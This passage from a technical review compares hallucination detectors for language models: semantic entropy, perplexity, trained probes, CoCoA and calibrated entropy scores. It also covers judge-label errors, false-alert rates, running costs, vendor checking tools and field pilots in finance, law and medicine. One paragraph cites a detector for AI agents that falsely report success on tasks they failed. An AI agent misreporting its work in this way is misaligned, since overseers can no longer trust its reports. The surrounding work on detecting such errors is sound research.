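| Tool use | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
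| Multilingual reading | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Among the five untrained scores, self-evaluation ranks first on question answering, mathematics and code, but last on multilingual reading. The two versions of SelfCheckGPT each rank first on one task, and perplexity ranks first on the other three. Semantic entropy ranks last on five of the eight tasks. On question answering, it ranks 13th of 17, counting both versions of SelfCheckGPT.

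Self-evaluation also did slightly better with larger models. On the seven datasets that Li and colleagues used with Llama-3.3-70B, its AUROC averages 0.70 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.72 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.74 for Llama-3.3-70B. Kadavath and colleagues found a trend in the same direction in 2022.

Semantic entropy's low ranking may be partly due to the implementation. OpenHalDet weights each sample by the probability of its whole text, without correcting for length. If two samples of 10 and 20 tokens both have an average token probability of 0.7, their weights are 0.97 and 0.03. If they disagree, their entropy is 0.13 nats, compared with 0.69 if they were weighted equally. Long mathematical solutions are also a problem, because two correct solutions with different steps may not entail each other.

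Such choices can change which detector scores higher. Li and colleagues and Janiak and colleagues both reported results for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA without examples in the prompt, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Semantic entropy scored 0.71 in the first study and 0.83 in the second, while perplexity scored 0.91 and 0.79. Besides the weighting, the studies differed in their prompts, the number of samples and the treatment of refusals, which OpenHalDet excludes.

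OpenHalDet also chooses the direction of each score on the test set, so no AUROC can fall below 0.5. This hides detectors that rank answers in the wrong direction and inflates the AUROC of weak ones, especially on small datasets. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has only 33 test answers for Llama-3.2-3B. If a third of them belonged to one class, random scores would average an AUROC of about 0.59 under this rule. Perplexity's AUROC on this dataset was 0.53, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.77.

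### What the scores cost

Li and colleagues measured running times for Llama-3.2-3B on one Nvidia H800 processor, using up to 100 questions from each of four datasets. The table gives the average time and the extra text each method needs per question. Its AUROCs come from the full results on the same datasets. The AUROCs that the paper prints beside the times differ noticeably for several detectors (0.77 instead of 0.67 for perplexity), probably because the timing runs had so few test answers.

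| Method | Extra answers | Extra tokens | Seconds per 100 questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA, trained on hidden states | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 0.72 |
| Self-evaluation | 1 | 68 | 173.9 | 0.66 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 5 | 224 | 435.3 | 0.70 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 5 | 224 | 441.1 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 224 | 443.8 | 0.58 |

The last three methods spend nearly all their time sampling. Methods that compare the samples by meaning take less than 10 seconds longer than length-normalised entropy, which does not. Using fewer or shorter samples would therefore save much more time than using a faster NLI model. The times for trained detectors exclude labelling their training answers.

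The paper's listed time of 5.1 seconds for SAR, a method that weights samples by their similarity, looks wrong. SAR uses the same five extra answers as the slower methods, so the figure apparently omits the time to generate them.

### Errors in the judge's labels

A judge can reject a correct answer because its reference answers are incomplete. In the human check, GPT-4o mini marked 24 of the 130 correct answers as wrong. Li and colleagues accordingly describe their labels as a scalable substitute for human judgement that does not guarantee factual accuracy. Their study and the one by Janiak and colleagues both rely on GPT-4o mini, so agreement between the results could partly reflect that model's biases.

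Label errors are most dangerous when the same model labels the answers and serves as the detector. Suppose 60 answers are correct and 40 are wrong. The detector gives a high risk to 30 of the wrong answers and a low risk to everything else, so its true AUROC is 0.875. If the same model then labels the 10 missed errors as correct, the measured AUROC rises to 1. An unrelated judge that made the same number of label errors, but at random among the 40 wrong answers, would lower the AUROC from 0.875 to about 0.82.

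Santilli and colleagues warn about this overlap, though they note that errors by a good judge are fairly rare. Access to the reference also helps the judge avoid mistakes it would make as a verifier. But two different models can share a bias toward certain vocabulary or style, which is harder to spot than a shared length bias.

In OpenHalDet, MIND and SAPLMA are trained and tested on labels from the same judge, GPT-4o mini. If the judge often rejects a certain kind of correct answer, the classifiers can learn to reject it too, which raises their AUROC. This could account for part of their lead over untrained methods. Testing all the methods against human labels on a modest random sample of the test answers would show whether the lead remains.

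### Earlier results under better labels

The evidence for semantic entropy comes from both word-overlap labels and model judges. Kuhn and colleagues used word overlap in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the answers in their main experiment. In the audit by Janiak and colleagues, semantic entropy had the highest average AUROC of the six detectors under judge labels in three of four combinations of model and prompt. Perplexity was slightly ahead in the fourth, which was Llama with examples in the prompt. Small improvements on semantic entropy are less secure, because many of the newer methods gain 0.01 to 0.05 in AUROC, while changing the labels moved semantic entropy's own score by 0.07 for Mistral.

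Relabelling sharply lowered perplexity's measured performance as a detector for Mistral but barely lowered it for Llama, so how well token likelihood works seems to depend on the model. Newer likelihood scores still need the same test. In 2026, Qiao and colleagues labelled most of their question-answering data by embedding similarity and by ROUGE-L. Their word-pair score averaged 0.80 and 0.79 respectively across four models and four datasets. On RAGTruth, where people labelled the answers, it reached 0.59 and perplexity 0.47. The tasks also differ, so the labels alone may not explain the lower figure. Answer length could plausibly affect the score too, because it uses the least confident pair in the answer. If each pair had an independent 5% chance of looking doubtful, an answer with 3 pairs would have a 14% chance of containing a doubtful one, and an answer with 30 pairs would have a 79%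 chance.

Among verifier outputs, self-rating does much better in OpenHalDet than in earlier tests, which made it look close to useless. It averages 0.73 on question answering in OpenHalDet, while Hamidieh and colleagues found 0.486 for P(True) with Mistral-7B. The models and prompts changed along with the labels, so better labels may not be the reason.

The audits are least informative about evidence compatibility. None of OpenHalDet's 16 detectors is a dedicated evidence checker, although self-evaluation receives the retrieved passages as part of the question. The main results for evidence checkers come from RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact, which have human labels, so word overlap could not have inflated those results. Human labels also contain errors, as disagreements between RAGTruth's annotators show.

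## Evidence on conditions of use

A detector with a high AUROC on well-labelled answers can still be unusable in a live service. The operator has to choose a threshold, keep false alarms few enough for reviewers to handle, and return a verdict before the user acts on the answer. The detector also has to keep working when the provider replaces the underlying model.

### How many alerts are false

Suppose a service gives 10,000 answers, of which 2% are wrong, and its detector catches 80% of the wrong ones with a false-positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 160 of the 200 wrong answers and 490 of the 9,800 correct ones, so 75% of its alerts are false. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are wrong, $r$ the share of those caught and $f$ the false-positive rate, then:

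$$\text{share of alerts that are false} = \frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f + \pi r}$$

If 20% of the answers were wrong, the same detector would raise 1,600 true alerts and 400 false ones, so only 20% of its alerts would be false. Its AUROC could be the same in both services.

*HalluPeer* (2026) tested detection where errors are rare, using 1,161 genuine reviews of scientific papers, 20 of which experts found to contain hallucinations. A Qwen3-32B model trained for the task flagged 272 reviews, including all 20, so 93% of its alerts were false. Claude Opus 4.7, prompted without task-specific training, caught 17 of the 20 with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, or three to four false alarms. With so few errors, the difference between catching 17 and 20 could be due to chance, but the difference in how many alerts reviewers would have to check is too large for chance to explain.

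*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for AI agents that report success on tasks they failed. It achieved AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.95 on two benchmarks. When it flagged 10% of the runs, it caught 72% of the false reports, but half of its alerts were wrong. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 5%.

Some published operating points would overwhelm a service with false alerts. With a false-positive limit of 30%, the full detector in *The Detectability Gap* catches 66% of the diffusion model LLaDA's errors on TriviaQA. At those rates, in a service where 2% of answers are wrong, the detector would raise up to 2,940 false alerts and 132 true ones per 10,000 answers.

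### A bank's test of complementary signals

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested 13 detectors at the bank BNY for use when no trusted source text is available. The detectors use only sampled answers and token probabilities. Five of the seven datasets are public: finance and law questions, AmbigQA, HotpotQA, SQuAD and images of handwritten cheques. The researchers made the other two, which are summaries of invented financial texts with confusingly similar names and figures, and sets of questions about regulations and company filings. The long-document set has only 30 items, and the others have 154 to 200.

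Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers, and GPT-4.1 judged them. Of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, 26 gave a valid AUROC. The exceptions were Llama on the cheques, which was not tested because the cheques require vision, and Llama on the long documents, where the judge labelled every answer a hallucination.

Among questions answered wrongly, the share whose sampled answers formed a single cluster ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on the financial summaries. Standard semantic entropy is zero in all these cases, so it cannot detect these errors. Some of the agreement may come from the clustering, which grouped answers by embedding similarity instead of entailment. Two summaries that differ in one figure can have nearly identical embeddings. With GPT-5.4, von Neumann entropy, which keeps the degree of similarity, had an AUROC of 0.750 on the financial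 summaries, compared with 0.492 for standard semantic entropy, so the samples contained useful differences that the clustering discarded.

Token probabilities can supply some of the missing information. The study's TopK score combines uncertainty within each of the $N$ answers with variation between them:

$$U_{\mathrm{TopK}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i + \mathrm{Var}_i(\bar{\ell}_i)$$

$H_i$ is the average entropy over the $k$ most probable tokens at each position of answer $i$, and $\bar{\ell}_i$ is the answer's average log-probability per token. Among single-cluster questions, the median TopK score was higher for wrong answers than for correct ones on six of the seven datasets. However, 21% to 56% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, scored below the median for correct ones, compared with about 50% expected from an uninformative score.

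### Gated, Stacked and CoCoA

The Gated method chooses a signal according to the number of clusters $K$:

$$s = \begin{cases} \mathrm{SE}, & K \ge 2 \\ \sigma(w^\top f + b), & K = 1 \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ contains token features from all the samples, and the second line is a logistic regression trained on labelled single-cluster questions. The rule compares entropies directly with probabilities. A question where nine of ten answers match has an entropy of 0.33, so it ranks as less risky than a question with ten matching answers and a predicted risk of 0.6, even if it is riskier.

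The Stacked method avoids this mismatch by training one logistic regression on the token features, a measure of semantic dispersion and the number of clusters. It first compresses them to at most 15 variables. Both methods need labelled answers from the intended use, and the study does not test whether a trained detector transfers to another dataset or model. Earlier ensembles transferred fairly well between similar datasets, but they were not tested for transfer between models either.

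CoCoA needs no labelled answers for training. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply the uncertainty of the answer that the user receives, $y_*$, by its average difference in meaning from $M$ samples:

$$U_{\mathrm{CoCoA}} = u(y_*) \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - g(y_*, y^{(i)})\bigr)$$

The first factor can be the answer's negative log-probability or its length-normalised version, and $g$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. An answer with probability 0.6 has a negative log-probability of 0.51. Its score is 0.05 if its average similarity to the samples is 0.9, and 0.31 if the average is 0.4. If all the samples match the answer exactly, the score is zero even when the token probabilities are low, so CoCoA can miss consistent errors too.

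Vashurin and colleagues measured performance by a ratio that is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for rejecting the worst answers first. On question answering, combining perplexity with sampled answers raised this ratio above that of perplexity alone, from 0.53 to 0.57 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.59 to 0.61 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.63 to 0.65 for Falcon 3 7B. Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity alone in these tests, scoring 0.40 to 0.48.

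### Which method led at the bank

Stacked had or shared the highest AUROC in 11 of the 26 comparisons, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five, Gated in three, and the purely semantic scores in one. (The total is 27 because of a tie.) The best version of Stacked was within 0.05 of the highest AUROC in 20 comparisons. Counting this way favours methods with several versions, and Stacked had three while TopK had one.

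The table shows AUROCs for GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study. The Gated and Stacked columns use semantic entropy corrected for unseen meanings, and the CoCoA column uses the probability of the whole answer.

| Dataset | Standard semantic entropy | TopK | CoCoA | Gated | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.507 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.611 | 0.713 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.649 | 0.611 |
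| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.409 | 0.516 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.691 | 0.710 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.655 | 0.678 |
| Long documents | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.435 | 0.725 |
| Cheques | 0.500 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.809 | 0.802 |

With GPT-5.4, methods that need no training labels performed best or tied for best on six of the seven datasets. With Llama, the trained classifiers performed best in four of five. CoCoA performed best on AmbigQA with every model.

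The 95% confidence intervals, calculated for GPT-4.1-mini, are too wide to settle most of these rankings. On every dataset, the top-scoring method's interval overlaps that of at least one other method. On the finance and law questions, for example, Stacked scored 0.746 (0.67 to 0.82) and TopK 0.735 (0.66 to 0.81). On the long documents, CoCoA scored 0.728 (0.53 to 0.92).

Pawar and colleagues also compared how many errors each method catches at false-positive limits from 1% to 15%. At limits of 1% to 3%, TopK caught the most errors on AmbigQA and HotpotQA, Stacked on SQuAD and the finance and law questions, and Gated on the cheques. CoCoA overtook TopK on AmbigQA at higher limits. Raising the limit from 5% to 15% greatly increased the number of errors caught on SQuAD, the cheques and the finance and law questions, but increased it only slightly on the other two financial datasets.

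The test sets are too small to support conclusions about the strictest false-alarm limits. The researchers tested on a fifth of each dataset at a time, about 40 questions for the larger ones. One false alarm among 40 correct answers is a rate of 2.5%, so limits of 1% and 2% both allow none. For the long documents, each test had only six items, so even the 15% limit allows no false alarms. This probably explains why relaxing the limit made little difference there.

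### When the model or its settings change

Changing the model can reverse a detector's ranking. On SQuAD, TopK had an AUROC of 0.451 with GPT-4.1-mini, slightly worse than chance, and 0.745 with GPT-5.4, the best of the 13 methods. On the long documents, Gated fell from 0.731 with GPT-4.1-mini to 0.435 with GPT-5.4, though the sample is tiny.

Detection results changed even when the researchers generated answers again with the same model. TopK's AUROC on the financial summaries was 0.610 in the first GPT-4.1-mini run and 0.309 in the second, and Stacked's AUROC on the finance and law questions fell from 0.746 to 0.634. These changes are larger than most of the differences between methods, though chance may not be the only cause because the second run used a text-only setup.

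Temperature also had opposite effects on different datasets. On AmbigQA, the average AUROC of the Stacked versions peaked at 0.700 at a temperature of 0.5 and fell to 0.461 at 1.2. On HotpotQA, it rose from 0.634 to 0.706 over the same range, while the share of questions with a single cluster fell from 89% to 79%. Ten samples gave the highest average AUROC across the six text datasets, but the best number varied, and more samples did not consistently help. These tests left out CoCoA.

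The number of alternative tokens the provider reveals can also affect detection. With three candidates per position instead of one, Stacked's average rose from 0.634 to 0.741 on the finance and law questions but stayed at 0.77 on SQuAD. GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate, so TopK could measure only the variation between answers.

### Estimating semantic entropy from fewer samples

Sampling takes up nearly all the running time of dispersion detectors, as OpenHalDet's timings showed. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, reduce the number of samples with a Bayesian estimate. Instead of treating the observed shares as exact, they start with a prior belief about the probability of each meaning and update it with each answer. If $c_j$ of $N$ answers have meaning $j$ and there are $K$ possible meanings, the expected entropy is:

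$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \psi(K\alpha + N + 1) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha + c_j}{K\alpha + N}\,\psi(\alpha + c_j + 1)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the prior. With two possible meanings and $\alpha = 1$, two matching answers give an expected entropy of 0.46 and ten give 0.25. Ordinary semantic entropy is zero in both cases, although ten matching answers are much better evidence of agreement.

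The full method also uses token probabilities. If the model gives the exact answer "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the meaning "Paris" must have at least that probability. With two possible meanings, the entropy then cannot exceed 0.33, so even one sample is informative. The number of possible meanings is unknown in practice, so the researchers estimate its distribution from 200 training questions.

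An adaptive version of the Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy stops sampling once the variance of the estimate is low enough, though the paper prints the inequality for this rule the wrong way round. On average, Ciosek and colleagues needed 41% fewer samples to match the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy. They tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-Small-24B on four question sets. For Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, the Bayesian estimate with two samples had an AUROC of 0.737, about the same as the ordinary estimate with five (0.734). For Mistral on TriviaQA, the Bayesian estimate's advantage with five samples was only 0.003.

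Adaptive sampling may not reduce delay even when it uses fewer samples, because it must examine each answer before deciding whether to request another, while a service can generate a fixed set of ten in parallel. It also estimates the same quantity as fixed sampling, so it still misses errors that the model repeats consistently across samples.

### Detectors that need no extra samples

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced semantic entropy probes, the small classifiers on hidden states that SEReDeEP, described earlier, also uses. Training them takes ten sampled answers per question, but the researchers did not need to know which answers were correct. Once trained, the probes do not require sampling, which increases computation five- to tenfold. Some worked before the model had written any of its answer.

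On a dataset left out of training, the probes for Llama-2-7B had an AUROC 0.077 higher than probes trained on correctness labels, but they still did worse than sampled semantic entropy. The tests used Llama 2 and 3, Mistral-7B and Phi-3. Customers who cannot see a model's hidden states cannot use the method.

The Calibrated Entropy Score needs token probabilities from only one answer. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, developed it at the bank JPMorganChase. They compute the entropy of the model's prediction at each token, then compare the answer's mean entropy $\bar{h}$ and maximum $h_{\max}$ with a reference collection of token entropies:

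$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{\hat{F}_0(\bar{h})\,\hat{F}_0(h_{\max})}$$

$\hat{F}_0(z)$ is the share of reference tokens whose entropy is at most $z$. If the mean entropy is higher than that of 60% of the reference tokens and the maximum is higher than that of 99%, the score is 0.77. The reference tokens can come from correct answers or, in the unlabelled version, from all available answers.

The researchers tested ten models on eight question sets, with 500 answers for each combination, and GPT-4.1-nano labelled the answers. The unlabelled version was statistically indistinguishable from several methods that need repeated samples, but it barely outperformed perplexity, which needs the same access. Averaged over the eight question sets, it scored 0.665 with Llama-3-8B and 0.678 with GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.660 and 0.674 for perplexity.

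The paper also proves that the score's false-positive rate falls exponentially with answer length $m$, assuming that token entropies are independent:

$$\mathrm{FPR} \le \exp\left(-\frac{2m(\mu - \mu_0)^2}{(\log d)^2}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the vocabulary size, and $\mu - \mu_0$ is how far the threshold on mean entropy lies above the average for correct answers. For 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 128,000 and a difference of 0.5 nats, the formula guarantees only that the rate is at most 70%. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weak on answers shorter than ten tokens. They also used the same answers to build the reference and test the score, though this overlap matters less for the unlabelled version.

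### Checks that providers offer

Several companies sell or distribute tools that check answers against documents. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes a self-check for answers based on retrieved text, and Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* lists products from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. The availability of these products is not evidence of their error rates in a customer's service.

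OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* describes a tool that searches a customer's documents and flags claims that those documents contradict or do not support. OpenAI recommends starting with a confidence threshold of 0.7 and raising it to avoid borderline flags. It tested the tool on 300 statements about three companies, half of which were false or unsupported. AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, depending on the checking model and the size of the document collection.

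Because that test set has about as many false statements as true ones, the checker's flags look more reliable than they would be in most services. At the threshold where the default checker, GPT-4.1-mini, caught 80% of the false statements, 81% of its flags were correct. This implies that it also flagged about 19% of the true statements. At those rates, only about 8% of flags would be correct in a service where 2% of statements were false.

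The delay may also rule out checking an answer before the user sees it. The median check took 7 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and 34 seconds with GPT-5, and the slowest 5% of GPT-5 checks took nearly nine minutes or more. Adding documents made the default checker less accurate. Its AUROC fell from 0.91 with a 1 MB collection to 0.80 with 105 MB. If the checking model returns malformed output, the tool does not flag the answer, so an operator needs to monitor such failures separately. OpenAI supplies a program that measures accuracy and delay on a customer's own data. Those measurements would be more informative than these results, which come from older models.

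### Measurements from clinical, legal and financial use

Few error rates from live services have been published. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a four-week pilot in finance with 24 analysts at one firm. The system splits answers about company filings into claims, checks them against text and tables, and recalculates derived figures such as profit margins. Over 1,847 queries, its false-positive rate was 6.1% and its miss rate was 3.8%, based on the analysts' corrections.

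The 27 recorded misses include only errors that an analyst noticed, so the true miss rate could be higher. The researchers report a miss rate of 8.6% in the laboratory test, where experts had labelled the claims. They describe the pilot as uncontrolled and its figures as imprecise. The system was fast enough for interactive use, with 95% of queries taking at most 3.8 seconds. The detector's F1 fell from 0.91 on answers by GPT models to 0.88 on answers by Llama-3-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

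*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a live test of a checker for the output of AI agents. The checker raised no alerts in 12 days, so its precision could not be calculated. People found no relevant failures during that time either. The test shows that the checker raised no false alarms, but it does not show whether the checker can catch a real error.

Other studies in these fields used labelled test sets instead of a running service:

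- **Clinical:** *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) found that semantic entropy performed at about chance level on models that interpret endoscopy images. A detector that uses hidden states had an AUROC above 0.79 for all five models. The paper expects acceptable precision at 80% recall, but precision also depends on how often the models are wrong.
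- **Legal:** For a legal chatbot, the detector in *HalluDetect* (2025) caught 81% of hallucinations, and 55% of its flags were right. Two existing checkers caught at least 97%, but only 28% to 31% of their flags were right, partly because they flagged suggestions and questions.
- **Financial:** In a 50-answer check, the detector in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) missed 1.1% of overt hallucinations but 46.6% of errors in the size of a figure.

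To measure misses in a live service, experts would have to review a random sample of the answers that the detector did not flag. In the service with 2% errors, 40 errors remain among 9,350 unflagged answers, so experts would find only about four errors in a sample of 1,000. The amount of reviewing required may be one reason so few field measurements exist.
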